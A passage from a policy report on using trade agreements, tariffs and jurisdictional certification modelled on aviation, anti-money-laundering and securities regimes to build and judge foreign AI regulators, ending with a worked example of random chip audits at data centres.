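The annex also gives American officials a limited role inside Peru. The United States can ask Peru to check whether a particular timber shipment is legal. Peru must then visit the exporter or another company in the supply chain, and give the United States 20 days' notice. American officials can ask to join the visit. If Peru refuses, the United States may turn the shipment away. Peru has 45 days to report its findings, or 75 if it makes a visit. If a company lied, the United States can also block its other products made from protected tree species, at least until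 a new audit clears the company.

The treaty sets no amount for American help, but the United States had spent more than $60 million on environmental programmes in Peru by about 2014, according to *United States – Peru Trade Promotion Agreement*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The money paid for training investigators and prosecutors, and for an electronic system to track timber from the stump to the port.

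Peru tested the penalty on December 14, 2018, when a government decree moved OSINFOR from the prime minister's office into the environment ministry. Within days, Democrats on the US House Ways and Means Committee, which handles trade, demanded that Peru revoke the decree. On January 4, the US government requested formal consultations, the first under the agreement. The two countries held technical talks on January 30, their environmental council met in Lima on February 21, and Peru annulled the decree on April 9 (USTR, 2019).

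The dispute ended in less than four months, without a panel or a tariff. The treaty's wording helped a great deal, because it required a "separate" agency and an agency inside a ministry clearly isn't one. If Peru had left OSINFOR where it was and cut its budget by half, the United States would have found it much harder to prove a breach.

Keeping the agency independent did not end illegal logging. In *La mitad del bosque en Perú*, an interview in the Peruvian business newspaper Gestión, OSINFOR's head put the share of timber with an illegal origin at 47.7% in 2023. About 35% of the illegal logging took place outside any permit area, where OSINFOR has no permit holder to inspect. Only 16% of timber businesses kept electronic records of the wood they handled.

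OSINFOR completed 840 inspections in 2025, covering about a million hectares, according to Gestión's *Entre la legalidad y la tala ilegal*. It confirmed the legal origin of about 504,000 cubic metres of timber and found that loggers had cut another 63,000 or so without authorisation. The unauthorised share, roughly one cubic metre in nine, is much lower than the national share, but it comes mainly from forests that already have permits.

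The United States has rarely used its power to check shipments. In September 2024, it asked Peru to verify five of them (Spiegelman, 2024, *USTR launches enforcement action against Peruvian timber trade*). The treaty gave Peru an inspectorate, OSINFOR, and protected the agency from one serious attack. But reducing illegal logging also depended on regional governments, sawmills and police, which OSINFOR doesn't control.

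### Mexico's labour courts and South Korea's privacy regulator

Mexico passed labour reforms before it received the benefits of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), signed in 2018. Mexican employers had often signed "protection contracts" with compliant unions. These contracts kept wages low, and many workers had never seen them. The boards that settled labour disputes included representatives of those same employers and unions. In an annex to the USMCA, Mexico promised independent labour courts and an independent body to register unions and collective agreements. Under the annex, the agreement might start late if Mexico didn't pass the necessary law. Mexico passed it in May 2019, and the USMCA took effect in July 2020.

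The US Congress provided $180 million over four years to help Mexico carry out the reform. American negotiators also obtained a rapid-response mechanism, which lets the United States act against a single factory. If American officials believe workers at a factory cannot organise freely, they ask Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to agree and 45 days to finish the review. Meanwhile, US customs can delay the final settlement of duties on the factory's goods. If the two governments still disagree, they can go to a panel. The factory may lose its tariff benefits and, after repeated violations, its access to the American market.

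The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao. Workers there voted down the old contract and later elected an independent union. The United States had opened more than 30 cases by early 2025. A penalty on one factory is much easier to use than a tariff on a whole country, because it hurts fewer American importers and spares other Mexican companies.

The national results are mixed. Mexican workers had until 2023 to vote on their existing collective agreements. They approved about 30,000 of an estimated 139,000, and the rest lapsed. That ended many sham contracts but also left many workers without a collective agreement. In March 2025 the US Labor Department cancelled its grants for labour programmes abroad, including those in Mexico. A regulator that relies on foreign money can lose that money because of an election in the donor country.

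South Korea strengthened its privacy regulator without a treaty requiring it. Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately, and the Commission considers the regulator's independence when it decides. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had few powers of its own until August 2020, when amendments took effect that made it a central government agency and gave it enforcement powers from the interior ministry and the communications regulator. The EU adopted its adequacy decision for South Korea in December 2021.

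In 2022 the Korean commission used its new position to fine Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won (roughly $70 million). But the country's financial regulator still supervises personal credit information, and the EU's decision doesn't cover the data under that supervision. The EU's offer was also only one reason for the reform. The Korean government wanted clearer data rules for its own technology industry, so a similar offer might not work on a government with no such plans.

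### The AI agreements of 2025 and 2026

Recent agreements on AI are mostly promises to cooperate. In September 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea the following month. Under each deal, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is to work with the partner's AI security or safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models but usually cannot punish anyone. None of the three is legally binding.

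The British deal soon showed how fragile this is. It made cooperation, including between researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, depend on progress in a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal because of disagreements over matters such as British food standards and the UK's tax on digital services.

The US–Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in October 2025, has more force because the United States may raise tariffs if it thinks Malaysia has broken its commitments. Malaysia promises not to impose a digital services tax on American companies and to cooperate on export controls. These duties protect American companies and control the movement of technology, but they don't require anyone in Malaysia to check how safely a lab trains a model.

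The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 is a political statement covering the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The United States signed it with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore is binding, but it deals with matters such as data flows, electronic contracts and consumer protection.

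| Agreement | AI body it names | Money for a regulator | Binding | Enforcement | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK technology deal | UK AI Security Institute | No | No | None | Signed September 2025; US suspended it in December 2025 |
| US–Japan technology deal | Japan's AI Safety Institute | No | No | None | Signed October 2025 |
| US–South Korea technology deal | South Korea's AI Safety Institute | No | No | None | Signed October 2025 |
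| US–Malaysia trade agreement | None | No | Yes, once in force | US can raise tariffs | Signed October 2025; US Supreme Court struck down the underlying tariffs in February 2026 |
| Pax Silica | None | No | No | None | Launched December 2025; new members in 2026 |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | None | No | Yes | Dispute settlement between the parties | Signed May 2025 |

None of these agreements requires a government to create, staff or fund an AI safety regulator. Only the agreements without penalties name a testing institute, so a partner could close its institute without breaking a binding promise.

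The American tariffs behind the Malaysian agreement may soon return in another form. On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies for producing too many manufactured goods. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), Malaysia could face a 25% tariff if the United States finds its consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. This gives Malaysia a strong reason to keep its promises to Washington. Although the proposal is unrelated to AI safety, it would have given Malaysia a strong reason to fulfill an AI safety duty if the agreement had contained one.

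### What an AI annex could require

Peru's forest annex is a better model for AI than any of the AI agreements. In the Johor case, the data centre's operator has the logs of the Shanghai developer's training run but no duty to show them to the European Commission. The annex solves a very similar problem by letting one government ask another to check a particular shipment, and the government that asks can send its own officials to watch.

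The EU and Malaysia reopened talks on a trade agreement in January 2025. An AI annex to the agreement could require Malaysia to set up an independent inspectorate for large data centres, with the power to enter them and copy training logs. If the Commission asked in writing, the inspectorate would have to visit a named site and report within 75 days on whether a developer had described its computing truthfully. Commission staff could attend with Malaysia's consent. Some tariff cuts would begin only when the inspectorate had opened and hired its first staff.

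If inspectors cost €60,000 a year each, the EU could fund 20 of them for €1.2 million a year, about a tenth of what the United States was spending annually on environmental programmes in Peru. The annex should state the number of staff or a minimum budget, because the main gap in Peru's text is that it specifies neither.

The penalty is harder to design. When Peru refuses a visit, the United States can turn away Peruvian timber, which hurts a Peruvian exporter. If Malaysia refused a visit, the EU could restrict the model, but that would mostly hurt the developer in Shanghai. The annex would have to let the EU penalise something Malaysia itself sells, such as electronics, and the EU would have to be willing to raise duties on those goods over a refused inspection. The EU might start with the products of the company that operates the data centre, as the Mexican mechanism does with the products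 of a factory, although many such companies export nothing.

A developer could also move its training to a country without an annex, so the EU would need similar terms with several hosts. Trade agreements take years. The US–Peru agreement took almost three years from signature to entry into force, long enough for a developer to train several generations of models. A shorter agreement on inspections alone would be quicker, but it would offer the host less in return.

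Trade and technology agreements can impose regulatory duties only on a country that wants what the other side offers badly enough to accept them. Malaysia might accept a European annex on regulation to sell more goods in Europe. The United States, where most of the largest labs have their headquarters, has no need to let another country design its regulators.

### Clauses on source code

Some trade agreements limit what a regulator may demand from a foreign software company. Companies feared that governments would demand their source code (the instructions that programmers write) before letting them enter a market, and then pass it to local competitors. Article 19.16 of the USMCA therefore forbids governments from requiring access to source code, "or to an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

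How far this protects an AI lab depends on what the regulator wants to see.

| What the regulator asks for | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| The model's answers to test questions | No |
| Safety test results, incident reports or records of computing | Generally no |
| The model's weights | Probably not, but a lab could dispute it |
| The code for training the model or filtering its answers | Yes |

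A regulator can learn a good deal about a model's dangerous abilities without reading any code. The model's weights are numbers produced by training, not written instructions, so they don't fit the ordinary meaning of source code. A lab might reply that the weights and the code together form an algorithm. That argument has some chance of succeeding, because the USMCA defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps to solve a problem or obtain a result.

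Under an exception in the USMCA, a regulator or court may require a company to make its code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but must protect the code against disclosure. The exception clearly covers an inquiry into one lab after an incident. It is less clear whether it covers a rule that every developer must submit its code before release. A regulator could call each review a specific examination, while a lab could object that the clause forbids routine demands on everyone. A government that wants such a rule would be safer asking for test access first and demanding code only if the tests raise a concern.

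The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, whose members include Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, has no similar exception for regulators in its source-code article. But that article covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, and governments can also rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The EU's recent agreements usually give regulators more room to check whether software complies with the law.

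Clauses that restrict government demands for source code have limited effect on the AI Act, because the EU has no trade agreement containing one with either the United States or China, where most frontier labs are based. The Commission can therefore ask an American lab for source code under Article 92 without breaching such a commitment to the United States. Canada and Mexico do have this obligation to the United States under the USMCA, and Japan has it under a 2019 digital trade agreement. If Canada created a regulator for frontier models, it would have to fit the regulator's powers into the clause's exception.

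In 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. A government negotiating such a clause today would do well to explicitly exempt safety testing of AI models, which would place little burden on honest companies.

### Tariffs against digital rules

Trade pressure can also weaken a regulator. A clear recent example comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under this law. According to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere.

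President Trump replied the next day that he would "immediately initiate" an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government examine foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. He also wanted the penalties reversed. Two days before the fine, 25 members of Congress had already urged him to act against European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

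The investigation appears not to have begun by November 28, when Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion article in favour of it, was still urging the president to open it. But the United States also applied pressure through tariffs. In October it told the EU that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

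A tariff threat can outweigh a fine. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If sales stayed the same, raising tariffs on all those goods by one percentage point would cost about €5.3 billion a year, six times Google's fine. American importers would bear part of this, and higher prices would reduce sales, so the real cost to Europe is uncertain. But that cost would fall on carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with Google, and they would complain to their governments.

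Americans who support the threats argue that the European rules discriminate. Townhall points out that the EU fines American technology companies while spending billions of euros on European cloud and AI projects. It also quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, who called the money from another Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream". This remark helps the American case, because a regulator that expects to keep the money has a motive to fine foreigners regardless of the law.

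European officials answer that the law applies to companies because of their size and conduct. "We do not discriminate," Ireland's ambassador to the United States told Bloomberg, according to Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*. The Digital Markets Act also covers China's ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the Dutch travel site Booking.com, although Booking.com has an American parent. The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. An EU official calculated that Google's fine was 0.22%, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*.

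Europe's answer to the charge of discrimination is stronger on the text of the law than on its effects. Most of the companies the law covers are American, because American companies dominate these markets and a size threshold will always catch the market leaders. That alone doesn't prove discrimination. It would be stronger evidence if the Commission ignored a European company that did the same thing.

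The same argument is likely to arise over the AI Act, since the most capable models come mainly from American labs. The Commission has a fairly good answer so far, because its first requests for information also went to Chinese companies. Its answer would be stronger if it examined the French lab Mistral AI as closely as it examines comparable American labs. An AI Act fine could also provoke a larger quarrel than Google's did, since the maximum, 3% of turnover, is more than 13 times the share of revenue that Google had to pay.

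It is hard to tell whether Washington's threats have changed what the Commission does. It fined Google despite earlier warnings, which suggests that the threats don't always work. But the fine was small compared with the maximum, and outsiders can't know whether the Commission based the amount on the facts of the case or on the trade talks. Threats may also lead a regulator not to open a case at all, and outsiders wouldn't see that effect.

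The United States also puts pressure on other governments over how they raise money from technology companies. In November 2026 the US State Department opposed a proposal by the European Council's president, António Costa, for an EU-wide digital services tax. According to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, the tax would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe. All member states would have to agree to it, and Ireland is among those that are reluctant. An annual fee on AI labs to pay for their supervision would be far smaller and easier to justify, but the EU should expect a similar objection from the US.

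### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On November 20, 2026, Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would take over the facilities and that the jobs belonged in the United States. He gave no rate or date and admitted that he had not yet told his officials.

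He said he would not allow Google's planned $15 billion investment in AI infrastructure in Finland, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. Finland is an EU member that faces no restrictions under the American chip rules, so even a close partner can't assume that its projects are safe from being blocked.

The threatened tax may never take effect. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that the US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and that Trump did not identify a law he would use. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January 2027. The large cloud companies would also lobby hard against the tax, since many of their foreign customers want their data stored nearby. Building everything in the United States has become harder. Voters supported limits on data centres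 in 53 of the 54 local ballots decided by the day of the announcement.

If Trump imposed the tax, it would weaken countries that hope to regulate AI through the data centres on their territory, although he did not present it as a response to foreign safety rules. A country can inspect a data centre and demand its records only if someone builds it there. A government considering strict inspections would have to worry that the company might leave and that Washington might penalise the company for building there.

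It would also make an AI annex harder to negotiate with the United States. Malaysia, for instance, might agree to pay for an independent inspectorate in return for American investment and a secure supply of chips. It would have less reason to agree if a president could announce a tax on that investment before his own officials knew about it. Peru's annex worked partly because Peru could count on lower tariffs as long as it kept OSINFOR independent.

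## Judge a country's oversight and limit access if it falls short

A government that offers chips or lower tariffs in return for good oversight needs a way to tell whether the other country provides it. Few governments have the staff to inspect every foreign lab and data centre themselves, and most host countries would refuse. Under jurisdictional certification, an assessor instead approves a country's system of oversight, rather than each company or product in it. Aviation, banking and securities regulators have judged other countries this way for decades.

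### What to ask about a regulator

An assessor could judge a host country's AI regulator on seven points, but a government that wants a good rating can make each look better than it is.

| What to judge | Evidence to ask for | How a government can flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The statute, its exemptions and a recent example of each power in use | Pass a broad law, then exempt the most important sites |
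| Independence | Who appoints and dismisses the head, who approves hiring, and decisions that ministers disliked | Promise the head a fixed term, but leave an acting head in the job for years |
| Budget | Money spent on supervision in each of the last three years | Announce a large sum for future years, or count money for promoting AI |
| Technical staff | Filled posts by skill, staff turnover and samples of their technical reports | Count vacancies, outside consultants and retitled administrators |
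| Access to models and data centres | A log of visits and tests, with the notice given and anything the company withheld | Count tours that the company arranged weeks ahead |
| Cases opened | All complaints and investigations, including those the regulator dropped, and why | Open many cases against small firms and none against a large investor |
| Orders obeyed | For each order, the deadline, the date the company complied and the proof | Close a case when the company promises to comply, or announce fines and never collect them |

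A regulator's legal powers often exclude defence and national security. The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold exclusively for those purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that similar exemptions recur across the countries it covers. Governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist. If a data centre serves both an army and a commercial lab, the regulator may be unable to enter it. The assessor should at least ask how much computing capacity the exempt sites have.

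The number of cases is hard to interpret because a regulator with no cases may oversee well-behaved companies or may not be looking for violations. In chip controls, for example, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. According to The Vanguard USA, the allegation was that Speedmatrix may have been used to channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed replied that it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously". The allegation may be unfounded, but an assessor would want to know what officials had examined before they decided.

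Governments also adapt to whatever an assessor counts. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how rules fail when they rely on a measurable stand-in for their real purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the ban didn't cover a Soviet system whose missiles would come down before completing an orbit. If a rating of AI oversight counted inspections, regulators would have a reason to carry out many short ones.

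*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of two common failures: the certificate may not reflect actual practice, or the programme may not achieve its goals. It advises building certification on governance criteria that stay useful for years and updating the technical criteria as the technology changes. A rule that lets the regulator enter a data centre will last, while a list of approved safety tests could be out of date within months.

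A practical test is harder to prepare for than a questionnaire. The assessor could ask the regulator to find out within 30 days how many chips a named tenant used last month. To do this, the regulator needs a legal power, someone who understands the logs, and an operator that complies. If the regulator failed, the assessor would know where to look next.

The assessor should also set a minimum score for each criterion rather than rely on an average alone. If the seven criteria counted equally, a country with full marks on five would score 71% even if its regulator had never entered a data centre and companies ignored the regulator's orders.

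### How aviation rates governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. By January 2025 it had covered 187 member states, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. ICAO assesses each state's oversight and leaves the state to oversee the airlines.

ICAO's auditors check for eight elements: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, qualified inspectors, technical guidance, a licensing process, continuing surveillance, and a way to resolve safety problems. Each of their standard questions tests one element in one area, such as aircraft operations or accident investigation. If a state can't provide enough evidence of compliance, the auditors mark the question unsatisfactory and the state's score falls. ICAO publishes the scores, so anyone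 can compare countries.

States' average score in ICAO's aviation safety audits was about 68% at the end of 2024. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the lowest scores for resolving safety problems (57%), surveillance (63%) and qualified technical staff (63%). Asian Aviation reports the same three weaknesses for 2025. After a quarter of a century of audits, states still find it easier to write rules than to find and fix problems. AI regulators are newer and compete with rich companies for experts, so an assessor should expect a wider gap between rules and enforcement, and give more weight to access, cases and orders than to the text of the law.

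ICAO's audits lead to changes. Nigeria scored 70% in 2023 and 91% after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The audit probably caused much of the rise, because the Nigerian authorities worked through a corrective plan based on its findings. But a follow-up mission checks whether the state has fixed problems that auditors already found, so part of the rise may come from preparing for known questions. ICAO can also accept some corrections, mainly to laws and procedures, from documents alone.

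A state can also delay an audit. From 2022 to 2024, states had ten activities postponed in the safety programme and 34 in a parallel programme on aviation security, according to ICAO (2025). Many asked so late that ICAO couldn't arrange to audit another country instead. Both programmes increasingly depend on voluntary funding and on experts lent by member states. An AI certifier would need a rule that a country's approval lapses if the country keeps postponing its audit.

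Individual states impose the penalties; ICAO doesn't ground planes itself. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether countries whose airlines fly there meet ICAO's standards. It puts them in Category 1 if they do and Category 2 if they don't.

In May 2021 the FAA lowered Mexico's aviation safety rating to Category 2. The rating standards cover matters such as the regulator's technical expertise, inspection procedures and record-keeping, and a poor rating doesn't mean that the country's airlines are unsafe (The Independent, *FAA restores Mexico aviation to highest safety rating*). Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes, fly more often or switch to larger aircraft (Aviation Week, *FAA Restores Mexico’s Safety Rating, Enabling Transborder Expansion For Mexican Airlines*). American airlines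 also had to stop selling seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own names.

Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023. In the meantime, its Congress had amended the civil aviation law, partly to recover the rating, and the FAA had sent experts several times to help the Mexican regulator, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The rating gave Mexico a strong reason to act, but the FAA was helping at the same time, so nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone. The improvement may not last. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010, restored its rating about four months later, and found it below standard again in 2021.

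The penalty was well designed in that it froze Mexican airlines' growth but left existing flights alone. Passengers suffered little, and the airlines had a reason to press their government for reform. A chip-exporting country could do the same by letting a host country's data centres keep their chips but refusing new ones until the regulator improves. The penalty's flaw was that it let American airlines expand on the same routes while their Mexican competitors could not. A government that rates its competitors' regulators should therefore expect those countries to suspect its motives.

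### Warnings about dirty money

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors examine a country's laws and how well those laws work. Countries that have serious weaknesses but agree to fix them go on the grey list. Those that don't cooperate go on the black list, and FATF asks other countries to treat business with them as high risk.

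The grey list imposes no formal restrictions, but banks may leave a listed country to avoid the cost of extra checks, and investors may treat the listing as a warning. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the list. The estimate used quarterly data from 89 mainly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and controlled for other influences, such as growth, interest rates and credit ratings, selected by a statistical method.

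Earlier studies had often found little or no effect. A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates that inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, compared with 7.6% in the older estimate. For a country that produces $100 billion a quarter, roughly the size of Malaysia's economy, that means a loss of $1.3–2.6 billion rather than $7.6 billion. The newer estimate is the better guide to what a published list adds by itself, because the paper tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing. Banks and investors may react earlier, during the evaluation.

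The losses also continue after a country fixes the problem. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the lost flows after leaving the list, probably because banks rebuild relationships more slowly than they end them. A wrong or outdated rating could therefore hurt a country for years.

The United Arab Emirates, which also wants to host large AI data centres, was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. It set up a national office against money laundering in February 2021, after a critical evaluation but before the listing, which suggests that the threat of being listed was already having an effect. The UAE then increased fines and prosecutions while on the list, although it would have had some reason to do so anyway because it wanted to remain a financial centre.

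It is less certain that such reforms reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measure financial flows, not money laundering, and they cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance. FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether a country's system works in practice. An AI certifier could do the same from the start by asking for evidence that companies changed what they did.

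### A club that requires legal powers

Securities regulators often need evidence from abroad, for example to find out who owns an account used for insider trading. In 2002, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) set up an agreement for sharing such evidence. A regulator can join only after other members check that its national law lets it obtain the evidence and pass it to foreign regulators.

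Regulators that fell short had to wait on a separate list. South Korea and Uruguay were on it until assessors found that both had closed the gaps in their laws, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight*. The link between assessment and reform is unusually clear here because assessors named particular gaps and the countries then closed them. Both may have had other reasons to change their laws, but they at least learned through the agreement what to change.

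Staying outside IOSCO's agreement on cross-border enforcement cooperation (the MMoU) came to have more serious consequences over time. A regulator must sign it to become a full member of IOSCO, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. India also required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to live in a country that had signed the agreement or had a similar one with India (Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation*). Investors could therefore lose access to a large market because their own country's regulator was weak.

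IOSCO later added an enhanced agreement for regulators with stronger powers, such as compelling testimony and obtaining telephone records. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). Malaysian law therefore already lets one regulator gather evidence for foreign counterparts, and parliament could give a data centre inspector similar powers.

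A regulator's legal powers are easy to check, and the result leaves little room for argument. But a regulator can have every power it needs and too few staff to use them, so an AI agreement on this model would also need a way to check how members handle real requests.

### A proposal to certify countries for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues combine ideas from these systems to propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to supervise companies. The proposal covers civilian AI, particularly frontier models that could threaten public safety. It excludes military and intelligence systems, which the researchers expect to be much harder to agree on.

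The new organisation would set minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on advice from companies and academics. Its assessors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them reliably. Like FATF, they would also assess how well the laws worked in practice.

Trager and colleagues outline a licensing system as an example of what the standards could require. A country would license the development of models above a certain amount of training computation, such as 10^24 operations. It would also license the companies that train these models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to account for every chip they buy, protect the models they host, report customers that train frontier models and refuse service to unlicensed companies.

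In the Johor case, where a Shanghai developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, both thresholds would apply. At 40% of their maximum speed, the chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days. Malaysia would have to license the data centre and the developer before training began, and the developer would have to tell a Malaysian regulator about its data, hardware and plans. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at ten times as much computation. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the 10^24 threshold as methods improve, and in 2026 it would cover many models far from the frontier.

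Members would ban imports of any product that contains AI from an uncertified country, or that was made using such AI anywhere in its supply chain. They could also stop exporting advanced chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries.

Certification could require a country to write these bans into its own law. International agreements are often weakly enforced because punishing a violation also hurts the country that does it, so each member hopes another will act. If the bans were in each member's law, punishment would be the default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. But if a few important markets left, other members might stop enforcing the bans too, and the system could collapse.

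Countries would join mainly to keep access to other members' markets and chips. They would also gain some protection from dangerous models developed elsewhere, and their companies would face similar rules in each market. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor local companies, although it would still have to punish violations itself. A leading country could keep its labs' secrets at home because its own regulator would inspect the labs.

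Trager and colleagues cite the results of older systems as encouragement. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures show that certification can coexist with great progress, but better aircraft and engines explain much of aviation's record. FATF's figure measures compliance with its own recommendations, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

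### Whether the leading hosts would control the certifier

The countries with the most advanced labs might refuse to join an organisation they can't influence. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for these countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for countries with advanced nuclear technology, alongside seats for other states and outside experts. They leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. They also recognise that powerful countries' interests differ more over AI than over aviation.

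The United States would be the first hard case. It has no general federal law requiring labs to test their models, so an honest assessor would probably refuse to certify it. The members would then have to ban American AI products, which most of their businesses use. If the assessor approved the United States anyway, other countries would see no reason to take the standards seriously.

Older systems have had mixed success with powerful countries. ICAO had an unresolved safety concern about Russia at the end of 2024, so a large state can't always avoid a bad rating. But FATF has been gentler with its founders. In 2016 it found that the United States failed its standard on identifying who owns companies, yet it never put the country on the grey list. No G7 country was among the 19 on that list in February 2021.

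This objection rules out a worldwide system of bans for now. A smaller group could start by publishing assessments of its own members, using the same questions for each and assessors from several countries. A bad score for the United States would embarrass it without forcing anyone to stop buying its products. The group could add trade restrictions for particular risks later, once it had shown that it could criticise a powerful member.

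### Whether a border can stop software

A government can see an airliner arrive and ground it, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send them across a border in minutes. Customs officers also can't tell which model helped to design an imported car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control systems would have to develop further.

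How hard a ban is to enforce depends on the product. A ban could work fairly well for a lab that sells paid access to its model, because regulators can trace the lab's contracts, customers and payments. It would work badly for products that were only developed with some help from AI, since the seller may not know which models its suppliers used. A ban on open-weight models from uncertified countries could keep large companies from using them, but it would not stop private users or criminals.

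Advanced chips are physical goods made by a few companies, and a country needs thousands of them to host the largest training runs. Certification would therefore be easier to enforce by restricting chip exports than by banning imported products. The EU and its partners could ban products from uncertified countries themselves, but they would need the United States to block chip sales to those countries.

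*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* supports a narrower scope for a different reason. It compares nine policy areas on criteria that include whether harm crosses borders and whether companies can move to countries with weaker rules. It finds a strong case for international action on overseeing companies that supply computing power, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, but a weaker case on deciding who may have chips. A certifier could therefore restrict chip exports as the penalty but judge a country mainly on how it supervises data centres and models.

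### Who would pay for certification

A poor country might have to build an expensive regulator to keep access to technology that richer countries developed. The financial lists justify this worry, since Lagarda and Verastegui found that emerging and developing economies bore most of the fall in inflows. Aviation has a similar problem. At the end of 2024, the countries with unresolved safety concerns included Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia and Zimbabwe, as well as Russia.

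The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose would reduce the cost, since one team of experts could serve many countries. There is a precedent in Kyrgyzstan, where specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped fix a serious problem that an ICAO audit found in 2016. But ICAO's shortage of regular funding suggests that such help can't depend on donations. The countries with the largest labs should pay most of the certifier's budget, because their companies create most of the work.

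The duties should also depend on what a country hosts. A country with no frontier lab or large data centre has almost nothing to inspect, so it should be able to keep its approval by promising to notify the certifier before that changes. Malaysia, which hosts dozens of data centres, can reasonably be asked to employ inspectors.

The penalties need similar limits. If members stopped selling all AI products to uncertified countries, a hospital in a poor country could lose a diagnostic tool because its government had failed an audit. Refusing only new chip shipments to large data centres would pressure the people who profit from weak oversight and spare most users.

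### How to check a data centre

A regulator's reports are more convincing if the assessor can compare them with physical evidence. Checks on chips directly support export controls because they show where the chips are and who uses them. They also help indirectly with safety rules by revealing large training runs that a developer hasn't declared, but they can't show whether the resulting model is dangerous.

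Inspection needs no new technology. An inspector with an import record can choose serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show those chips. Suppose a company imported 1,000 chips and secretly sent 200 abroad. Each chip the inspector chooses has a 20% chance of being missing, so 14 random choices would reveal a gap about 96% of the time:

1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96

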